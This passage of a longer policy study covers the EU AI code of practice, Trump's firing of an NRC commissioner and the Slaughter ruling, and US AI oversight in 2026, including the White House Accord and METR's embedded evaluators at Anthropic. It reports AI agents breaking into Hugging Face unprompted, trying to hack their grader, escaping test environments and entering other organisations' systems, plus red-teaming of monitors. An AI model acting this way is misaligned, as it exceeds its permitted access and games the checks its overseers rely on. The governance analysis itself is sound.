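The European Union offers a recent test of Selznick's argument. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. The act left much of the detail to a code of practice. A company can show that it obeys the law by signing and following the code, or it can decline to sign and show this some other way.

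The European Commission's AI Office let anyone with a relevant interest join the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and nearly a thousand people and organisations did. They met online in four working groups from 30 September 2024. Independent experts chaired the groups, wrote the text and published three drafts for comment.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that AI companies had privileged access. The chairs held separate workshops with the companies that make the models. Other participants mostly had to send written comments or type questions into an online tool where people voted on which ones the chairs should answer.

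The Commission replied that the companies needed separate workshops because they would have to apply the code. It also pointed out that everyone could comment on every draft, that it shared summaries of the workshops with the other participants, and that the independent chairs wrote the drafts. This is a reasonable defence of consulting the companies, since rules protect people only if engineers can carry them out.

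The difference in access remains. In a two-hour meeting shared equally, a thousand people would have about seven seconds each, while 15 companies would have eight minutes each. The companies could also withhold their signatures, and a code that none of them signed would have embarrassed the Commission. From Selznick's account, one would expect influence to go to the participants whose cooperation the organiser needs, however many others take part.

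The text gives that expectation some support. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks every signatory would have to assess. The third draft moved it to an optional list, despite protests from civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, names four risks all signatories must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It mentions fundamental rights only as something to consider when looking for further risks.

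However, the chairs kept duties that companies disliked, including reports of serious incidents and, in many cases, outside evaluation of the most capable models. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The chairs may also have narrowed the list of risks on their own judgement rather than as a concession, since some of them had worried for years about the dangers that remained on it. The Commission badly needed the large developers to sign, and most did. Without a full record of the workshops, outsiders can't tell which changes the companies obtained by argument and which by threatening not to sign.

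### The dismissal of Commissioner Hanson

The law that created the NRC protected its members from the White House. The five commissioners serve five-year terms, one of which ends each June, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president chooses the chairman but could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A new president who takes office in January and fills seats only as terms end therefore cannot appoint a majority until the third summer.

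On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He complained that the United States had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, while only two of those the NRC had authorised since then had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for trying to protect people from "the most remote risks" without regard for the benefits they lost. Regulation is part of the explanation, but American electricity companies had also stopped ordering reactors because demand grew more slowly than they had forecast and construction went far over budget.

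Trump told the NRC to make facilitating nuclear power part of its mission alongside safety, citing a law that Congress passed in 2024 with support from both parties. He also told it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, cut staff, reduce its advisory committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum and rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by late November 2026.

Three weeks later, on 13 June, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Commissioner Hanson terminated by President Trump* (2025) quotes Hanson's statement that this was "without cause, contrary to existing law". He was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC opened, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Hanson was a Democrat, but Trump had first appointed him in 2020 (NOTUS, 2025). The Senate confirmed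 him in 2024 for another term, ending in 2029. *President Trump Fires Democrat Nuclear Safety Commissioner* (Siegel and Tamborrino, 2025) quotes the White House's explanation that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction".

The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025) argued that Congress had made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission independent to protect public health from any president's whims. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay the expansion of nuclear energy. Its warning is perhaps more telling because the society wanted more reactors.

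### Should a president be able to dismiss a regulator?

Hanson's protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could shield members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal without cause. Trump fired two FTC members in March 2025, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

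Chief Justice John Roberts based the ruling on accountability. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, so if commissioners can use the government's power against the president's wishes, no elected official is responsible for the result. Roberts relied on the same Hamilton essay that defends a single executive, and quoted James Madison's description of a chain in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community. He also doubted that independent agencies are independent in practice, arguing that they often become more subservient to Congress when the president doesn't control them.

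Stigler's theory also supports presidential control. The companies that the NRC regulates know its commissioners far better than most voters do. An industry may find it harder to win over a president, who answers to the whole country, than five little-known officials. The president can also replace a commissioner who has become too friendly with the industry. Truman made a similar argument in 1947 against letting part-time scientists run a grant agency, and Kemeny's group wanted a nuclear regulator whom the president could dismiss.

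Whether a commission is harder to capture than a single leader depends on how easily each commissioner can be won over and whether the commissioners judge independently. In an invented example, an industry has a 30 percent chance of winning over any one decision-maker. Its chance of winning over a majority of five independent commissioners is about 16 percent. If the commissioners can lose their jobs for disagreeing with the president, the industry needs to win over only the president, and its chance rises to 30 percent. But if the industry has a 70 percent chance with each person, it will win over a majority of independent commissioners about 84 percent of the time, so a president deciding alone is safer.

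Elections are also a weak check on decisions like these. Each voter has one vote to cover the economy, foreign policy and everything else. A reactor that a regulator approves in 2026 may not show a fault until the 2040s, and a president in a second term can't stand again.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, listed nuclear energy first among the functions that presidents and Congress had agreed to keep at a distance from party politics. She asked why the Court would still protect the Federal Reserve when the danger of political interference is just as real elsewhere. Roberts had exempted the Federal Reserve because of its historical roots in the early national banks. The Court held the same day that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official answer the charges against her before Trump dismissed her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire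 FTC member but not Fed director*).

Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of the worry. He wrote that Congress had given these agencies the power to write rules and judge cases on the understanding that the president would not control them. The president now holds those powers and can veto any bill to take them back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to recover what it gave away by simple majorities. Gorsuch wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing" and that the courts should return lawmaking to Congress and trials to judges and juries.

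The ruling decided only the FTC's case. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, who noted that the ruling did not explicitly end the protections at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity markets. Nor did it explicitly end them at the NRC. But the NRC, like the FTC, writes and enforces binding rules, and the justices gave those powers as their main reasons for calling the FTC's work executive. Sotomayor also listed the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Hanson would therefore have little hope of getting his seat back through the courts.

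A president may not need to dismiss anyone else. Jody Freeman, also of Harvard, recalled that the energy regulators resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal during his first term, and told Clark and colleagues that she strongly doubted they would do so again.

### The nuclear regulator after the order

Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman of the NRC in January 2026, rejects the idea that the agency has lost its autonomy. He thinks regulators must act more quickly because demand for power is rising (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, said in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget* that the agency had just finished its fastest-ever review of a second licence extension, in nearly half the time and at nearly half the cost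 that had been normal two years before. Faster reviews are not evidence of capture, since a slow regulator also does harm if coal plants run for longer as a result.

The changes to the rules are harder to judge. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, which requires plants to keep radiation doses below the legal limits and reduce them further where practical. The principle rests on the assumption that every dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Trump's order had said this assumption lacked a sound scientific basis. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) quotes Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, who said the NRC had correctly reaffirmed the assumption. But he objected that the proposal would let workers and the public receive higher doses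 to save the industry money. Nieh said that fixed limits were clearer and that the agency was "not lowering the bar".

If Lyman is right about the science, the regulators changed how much money a plant must spend to avoid a small risk, and did not distort the science to suit the White House. Physicists have no special authority over how much to spend, and an elected president has a good claim to make that choice. The claim would be much weaker if a president told the agency what the risk was.

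Another rule partly reconnects what Congress separated in 1974. Since October 2026, companies applying for a commercial licence have been able to reuse test data from reactor projects at the Defense Department and the Department of Energy, which inherited the old Commission's job of promoting nuclear power. Critics worry that this could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data may be classified, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC replied that it would still make its own safety findings, and added a passage to the rule saying so. Reusing good test data saves money, but the agency needs to be able to recognise bad data. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Nieh did not directly answer when senators asked at a hearing in May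 how the agency would check the data.

An overseer with too few experts has to trust what applicants tell it, whoever appoints its commissioners. Congress's auditors, the GAO, found in *Nuclear Power* (28 September 2026) that the NRC lost about 500 more people than it hired between July 2024 and June 2026. Most retired voluntarily, so the figure doesn't show how many left because of the order. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the senators that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting another 196 posts and reducing the budget of the agency's inspector general, who investigates it from within, by 24 percent.

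The NRC has also reorganised. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) describes a plan to combine licensing and inspection in each of three divisions, which cover new reactors, operating reactors, and materials and waste. Developers had complained that separating the two made schedules hard to keep. Under Laffont and Martimort's model, the change may have a drawback, because the people who approved a design and the people looking for its faults will now answer to the same manager.

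The latest change would narrow the role of the advisory committee whose warning about Fermi 1 the Atomic Energy Commission had kept private. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that on 17 November the NRC published a rule limiting the committee to reviews required by law and issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The committee would no longer review the agency's safety research every three years. It would also lose the right to propose a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days, a duty to reply that NIST did not have in 2007. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, and the commissioners could still ask the committee for other reviews. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December.

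## The White House task force and the outside evaluators of AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear reactors in the United States, but no federal agency licenses AI models, and a company can release one without official approval. Since the summer of 2026 the country has had two looser arrangements for overseeing frontier models, the most capable at a given time. In one, President Trump and a group of officials review models and negotiate promises from companies, mostly in private. In the other, companies let outside testers work in their offices and allow some of them to publish what they find.

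### The June order and its unpublished rules

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former "AI czar", raised concerns. On 2 June he privately signed a scaled-back version. If the reports are right, this was what C. P. Snow called court politics, since one adviser with access to the president had more influence than the officials who had prepared the order.

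The order deals mainly with hacking. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the review process. The NSA and other agencies had 60 days to design classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director, after consulting three other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. Access next goes to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. These might include firms that run power grids or banks, which could use the model to find and repair their weak points before attackers have it.

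Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Ropes & Gray doubts that participation will stay entirely voluntary in practice, because a company that opts out while its rivals take part may come under pressure from the government and its customers.

The NSA knows more about hacking than any other American agency, so it is a natural choice to run the tests. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds new ways in would be useful to it. The agency had the same conflict between fixing flaws and exploiting them when it helped write encryption standards. The order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse where government and industry can share the flaws that AI finds. However, the NSA's director still decides which models qualify, using criteria that nobody outside the government had a chance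 to comment on. Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and that foreign companies may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews on 1 August. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that the White House showed it that month to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller firms and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories, which know the rules, while everyone else has to guess.

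Secrecy makes sense for the tests themselves, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. But publishing the procedure would help no attacker, and small developers need to know how to apply, how long a review takes, who sees their model and what happens if they disagree with the result. NIST published its requirements for a new cipher in 1997 before anyone entered the contest, which is one reason losing teams accepted the outcome.

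### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on the subject. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term.

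Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a member, and names Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

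The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its report to Trump is due within 120 days, around 12 February 2027. The members also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three kinds of risk: attacks on computers and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and loss of control over models. Perhaps the most important question in the charter is whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards.

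The members disagree about how much oversight there should be. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) describes Bessent and Wiles as supporters of some oversight. They have quietly encouraged the voluntary reviews, which the Commerce Department manages and has already used on top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Clayton's job is to hold the group together, and he can only make recommendations. Trump makes the decision, so the committee advises but control stays with a single leader.

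Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that then has unintended consequences. This is the officials' main argument against writing detailed rules now. Kupor and Clayton also stress competition with other countries. In a CNBC interview reported by MeriTalk, Kupor said that no "magical kill switch" would stop adversaries from advancing if the United States slowed down.

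The history of encryption supports half of Kupor's argument about fixed rules. The 56-bit key of the 1977 standard was obsolete within twenty years, but NIST's procedure of open contests has lasted for almost three decades. A law on AI could likewise fix only the duties, such as reporting break-ins, admitting testers and responding to their findings, and leave the numbers to an agency that can change them. Those duties would not go out of date when a better model appeared. The argument about foreign competition is stronger against a law that slows training than against one that makes companies report accidents.

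Clayton has said he expects the government's methods to develop through dialogue, and pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both agencies get their authority from laws that Congress passed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the task force has no such legal basis and no strategy that would outlast it.

### Six companies and four layers

The promises from companies date from 29 September, when six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They were the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that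 each company accepted:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, with attention to hacking, biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

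A strength of the Accord is that it gives a worried engineer up to three routes to the board. The Morton Thiokol engineers who doubted the *Challenger* launch had only one way to pass their warning up, and it failed. But none of the Accord's four layers requires a company to tell the government or the public what the auditor found, so a warning can still go no further than the board. The Accord also covers only its signatories, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

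Trump called the Accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The choice matters because a company could pick a lenient auditor. Suppose four qualified auditors each have an independent 30 percent chance of wrongly approving weak controls. If someone else assigns one of them, weak controls pass 30 percent of the time. If the company chooses and can predict which auditors would approve, weak controls pass whenever at least one of the four would approve them, which is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, of the time. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the audit then works as a rule that any one approval is enough, rather than as an extra required approval.

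Officials answer the complaint about penalties by pointing to securities law. Curi reports that Kupor and others believe outside audits and direct reports to the board will carry serious consequences under that law. A director who has received a written warning cannot later tell shareholders that nobody knew. This could plausibly put pressure on companies, especially those that sell shares to the public. But securities law protects investors, who may profit from a product that harms other people.

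Kupor also told CNBC that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that their work was done. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the first dates, which came on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. By the end of December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The White House statement, quoted in CNA (2026), says part of the purpose is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

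Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor for a kind of audit that hardly exists yet, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promises remain voluntary, but a company that misses a published date has to explain itself, which was not true under the September text. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories also agreed that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws", which makes it harder for them to argue that the steps are unreasonable.

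### The government's own testers

The Commerce Department already has an office that tests AI models. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, and it is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its early work was quite open. In November 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a long technical report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute had run its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of how well its safeguards held. The report explained the methods in detail and included the instructions for the US institute's automated grader.

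That is the beginning of an evaluation network, in which several independent groups test the same technology and can publish their results. Since then the American part has shrunk. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, gives CAISSI's budget as $10 million a year. The office hired a director in April 2026, and the administration fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has filled in since. The office also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the office more money and support.

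Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the office, so the details are uncertain. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress a finding that embarrasses a company the president favours.

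Other people think that being closer to Trump could bring the office prominence and money. The Manhattan Project gives this view some support, because Groves got his factories built partly by threatening to go to Roosevelt. An office with $10 million and no permanent director also has little influence to lose. But Groves had to produce a bomb, which a test would show to work or not, whereas CAISI has to produce judgements that other people believe. If it reports privately to the White House and publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell a model that passed its tests from one that the president wanted to pass. Informal contact makes this worse, since a phone call leaves no record of who asked for a change. By the time of the report, closeness had not brought a permanent director or a visible increase in the budget.

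### Amodei's essay

The second arrangement came from inside the industry. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which was speeding up progress. The other was his alarm at an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. Its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being told to attack it. They had also tried to hack the program that graded their work.

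Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside testers lasting access to its systems, close to what an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

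Amodei calls these testers embedded evaluators. They would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they can check a company's practices at the level of "nuts and bolts". He said this step makes the others possible, because no company will slow down on a rival's word alone.

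An embedded evaluator can also see things that the June order's review will probably miss. The government gets 30 days with a model that the company is about to release. But Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all reported incidents in which models got out of a testing environment and reached other systems, and Anthropic alone has reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents happened during the companies' own testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage the risk, because a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company.

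### What the evaluators may see and publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company may share such details, after internal approval, when a question justifies it, and that it encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague.

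Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can insist on cuts in a few narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can say so publicly, as long as it does not reveal what was cut. Other METR staff, including those who have other projects with Anthropic, cannot see the work of METR's six people.

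These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that companies should allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose any limits on access and any cuts to their reports. According to a person Reuters spoke to, Anthropic had become more flexible in the negotiations by then. Trade secrets make such terms difficult to settle because a fact about how a company trains a model can be both valuable to a rival and essential for judging the danger.

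METR's team is the exception among the evaluators. Anthropic is building three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations of a set question | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | See more internal information | No approval needed; cuts that evaluators can challenge in public |
| 3 | Work with access close to an employee's | Much the same as level 2 |

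METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. A third partner is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported in September that Accenture's specialists would also have access "comparable to an employee's". By October Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except METR's as early and more limited. A company's "independent evaluators" can therefore include first-level reviewers, who can publish only what the company approves.

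### Who pays, and who knows whom

Anthropic says an evaluator must, among other conditions, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting these conditions. It has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free use of their models. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months, seven times what CAISI gets in a year.

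Accenture is harder to call independent. It and Anthropic together expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. It may still do honest, expert work, and it has a reputation to protect, but it would lose business if its evaluators reported that clients should not trust the product.

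Money is only part of the problem of independence, because very few people can judge a frontier model and many of them have worked together. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and written papers with him. Christiano later worked on AI safety at CAISI's predecessor. Even an honest evaluator who learned the subject from the same colleagues as a company's safety staff will probably share their concerns and oversights. Congress faced the same shortage of independent experts when it set up reactor licensing in 1954.

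Experts are worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, Reuters reports. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope of its work, its access and any other limits, so that readers can judge for themselves. This can help readers account for limits METR knows about, but not for any unconscious wish to please the company that chose it.

METR's past reviews are better evidence of its independence than its promises are. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May and based partly on material that Anthropic shared in confidence, found that the report did not adequately support this claim. A reviewer under Anthropic's influence would probably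 not have put that finding in its opening summary. METR also works with Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, and an evaluator that several companies want to work with can more easily criticise one of them. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

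### Is six people enough?

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from computer security professionals. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it was better than nothing, but wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Evaluators with employee-level access receive as many documents as employees do, and a small team could spend most of its time just keeping up.

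How much this matters depends on what the evaluators are looking for. Suppose six people can read one in twenty of a company's relevant documents and choose them at random. If only one document shows a lapse, they have a 5 percent chance of seeing it. If 45 documents show a bad practice, their chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90 percent. A small team can therefore be fairly good at discovering how a company usually behaves but very poor at discovering a single incident. In practice the team won't read at random. Staff can point it to the right documents or steer it away from them, which is why METR's request for private interviews matters so much.

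Some evidence suggests that a few skilled people can find many flaws. In March 2026 METR reported that a single employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But finding some flaws is much easier than certifying that none remain. Embedding evaluators should also make checking less dependent on trust. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it had to assume that many of the company's answers were honest, and it warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

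Giving outsiders wide access also creates a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, had a pass to Los Alamos. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its computers, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A larger team would read more documents but give thieves more people to target.

### The comparison with bank examiners

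Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the government examiners who work full-time inside large American banks. A bank, like an AI company, knows its own risks better than any outsider, and its mistakes can hurt people who never did business with it. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

A bank can't choose its examiners or send them home, and the agency behind them can fine the bank or force it to change. METR has none of these powers, but it can publish its findings, while American law keeps most bank examiners' findings confidential.

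Embedding examiners has a poor record in banking in some respects. In 2012 the main federal regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase when the bank's London traders lost more than $6 billion, but the examiners had not understood how large the risk was. Krell's wish for a bigger team is sensible, but a large team was not enough at JPMorgan, partly because the bank did not tell the examiners what they needed to know. Daily contact can also weaken independence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision after the financial crisis. He found that the supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks. One remedy is to move examiners between banks every few years. METR could do the same, although it has only six people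 to move.

No federal law requires Anthropic to give METR access, so the company can end it. Amodei has called the access permanent, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports his promise that evaluators can publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Ending the access would be embarrassing, because METR would be free to say what had happened. But an evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to soften its criticism. The experts who drafted the European Union's AI code may have had a similar reason, since they needed companies to sign it.

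*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law on frontier AI with five parts: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without restraint, and a slower pace of development. Under such a law, the company would no longer decide whether the evaluators stay.

### How Britain does it

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It sits inside the government's science ministry, as CAISSI sits inside the Commerce Department. It tests companies' models by agreement and has no power to block a release.

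The American and British testers differ in funding and in what they publish. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which puts the British budget at roughly $80 million, even though the most advanced AI companies are American. The British institute still publishes research and test results. Its independence depends on ministers choosing to leave it alone, since they could cut its budget or change its leaders, as the American government has done. The British example therefore doesn't prove that a legally independent body is necessary, but it does weaken the idea that a government tester must sit close to the head of government to get a decent budget.

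### The four questions

The questions that separated Bush's plan for a science foundation from Kilgore's also separate these arrangements.

| Question | White House reviews, task force and Accord | METR inside Anthropic | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The president decides policy; the NSA's director decides which models the review covers; each company decides on release | Anthropic | Ministers decide the institute's budget; each company decides on release |
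| Who may see the work? | Officials and selected companies; the tests are classified and the framework is unpublished | Six evaluators see most internal systems; the public sees their reports, with cuts | Institute staff see what companies agree to show; the public sees many of the results |
| Who may take part? | Officials, six companies, a few named outsiders, and groups the task force consults | Evaluators whom Anthropic has accepted | Government staff and the partners they choose |
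| Who can check or stop it? | Congress can pass a law; nobody can block a release under the June order | METR can object in public but can't block a release | The institute can publish a warning but can't block a release |

The White House arrangement is the more closed of the two American ones, but it has more potential power. A president persuaded that a model was dangerous could put more pressure on a company than a single published finding from METR could. METR's arrangement is more open about results, though one company designed it and chose who takes part. Neither gives ordinary citizens a seat, as a proposed citizens' assembly on AI would. Trump's announcement promised that the task force would talk to consumers, public-interest organisations and religious groups, but they can only advise, like labour on Kilgore's board.

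In all three columns, the company that earns money from releasing a model decides whether to release it. Because there are several such companies, the most optimistic one sets the pace. The argument for accepting this in 2026 is that no government body yet has enough staff who understand the models to do better. CAISI's recent history strengthens that argument, although the government is largely responsible for that history.

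A law that required embedded evaluators would still have to specify who appoints them. Companies could look for lenient evaluators, while the president might be able to dismiss any he appointed, as he dismissed Christopher Hanson from the nuclear commission. Congress could avoid both problems by setting the qualifications and having evaluators drawn by lot from everyone who meets them, much as the internet's engineers pick their nominating committee. In the earlier example with four auditors, this would lower the chance of approving weak controls from 76 percent back to 30 percent. The pool would have to be larger than it is today, since a lottery among a few people who all know one another would not change much.

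## Proposals for one AI project, several, or a public assembly

A law that put independent evaluators inside every AI company would still leave several companies competing to release the next model. Some people want to change the number of projects instead. Their proposals mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, and the superintelligence that might follow it. The boldest proposal is for the US government to combine all the leading American efforts into one project. Its supporters expect this to reduce racing between companies, improve protection against theft, and leave a president who saw danger with only one programme to stop.

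### The "Manhattan Project" recommendation and the Genesis Mission

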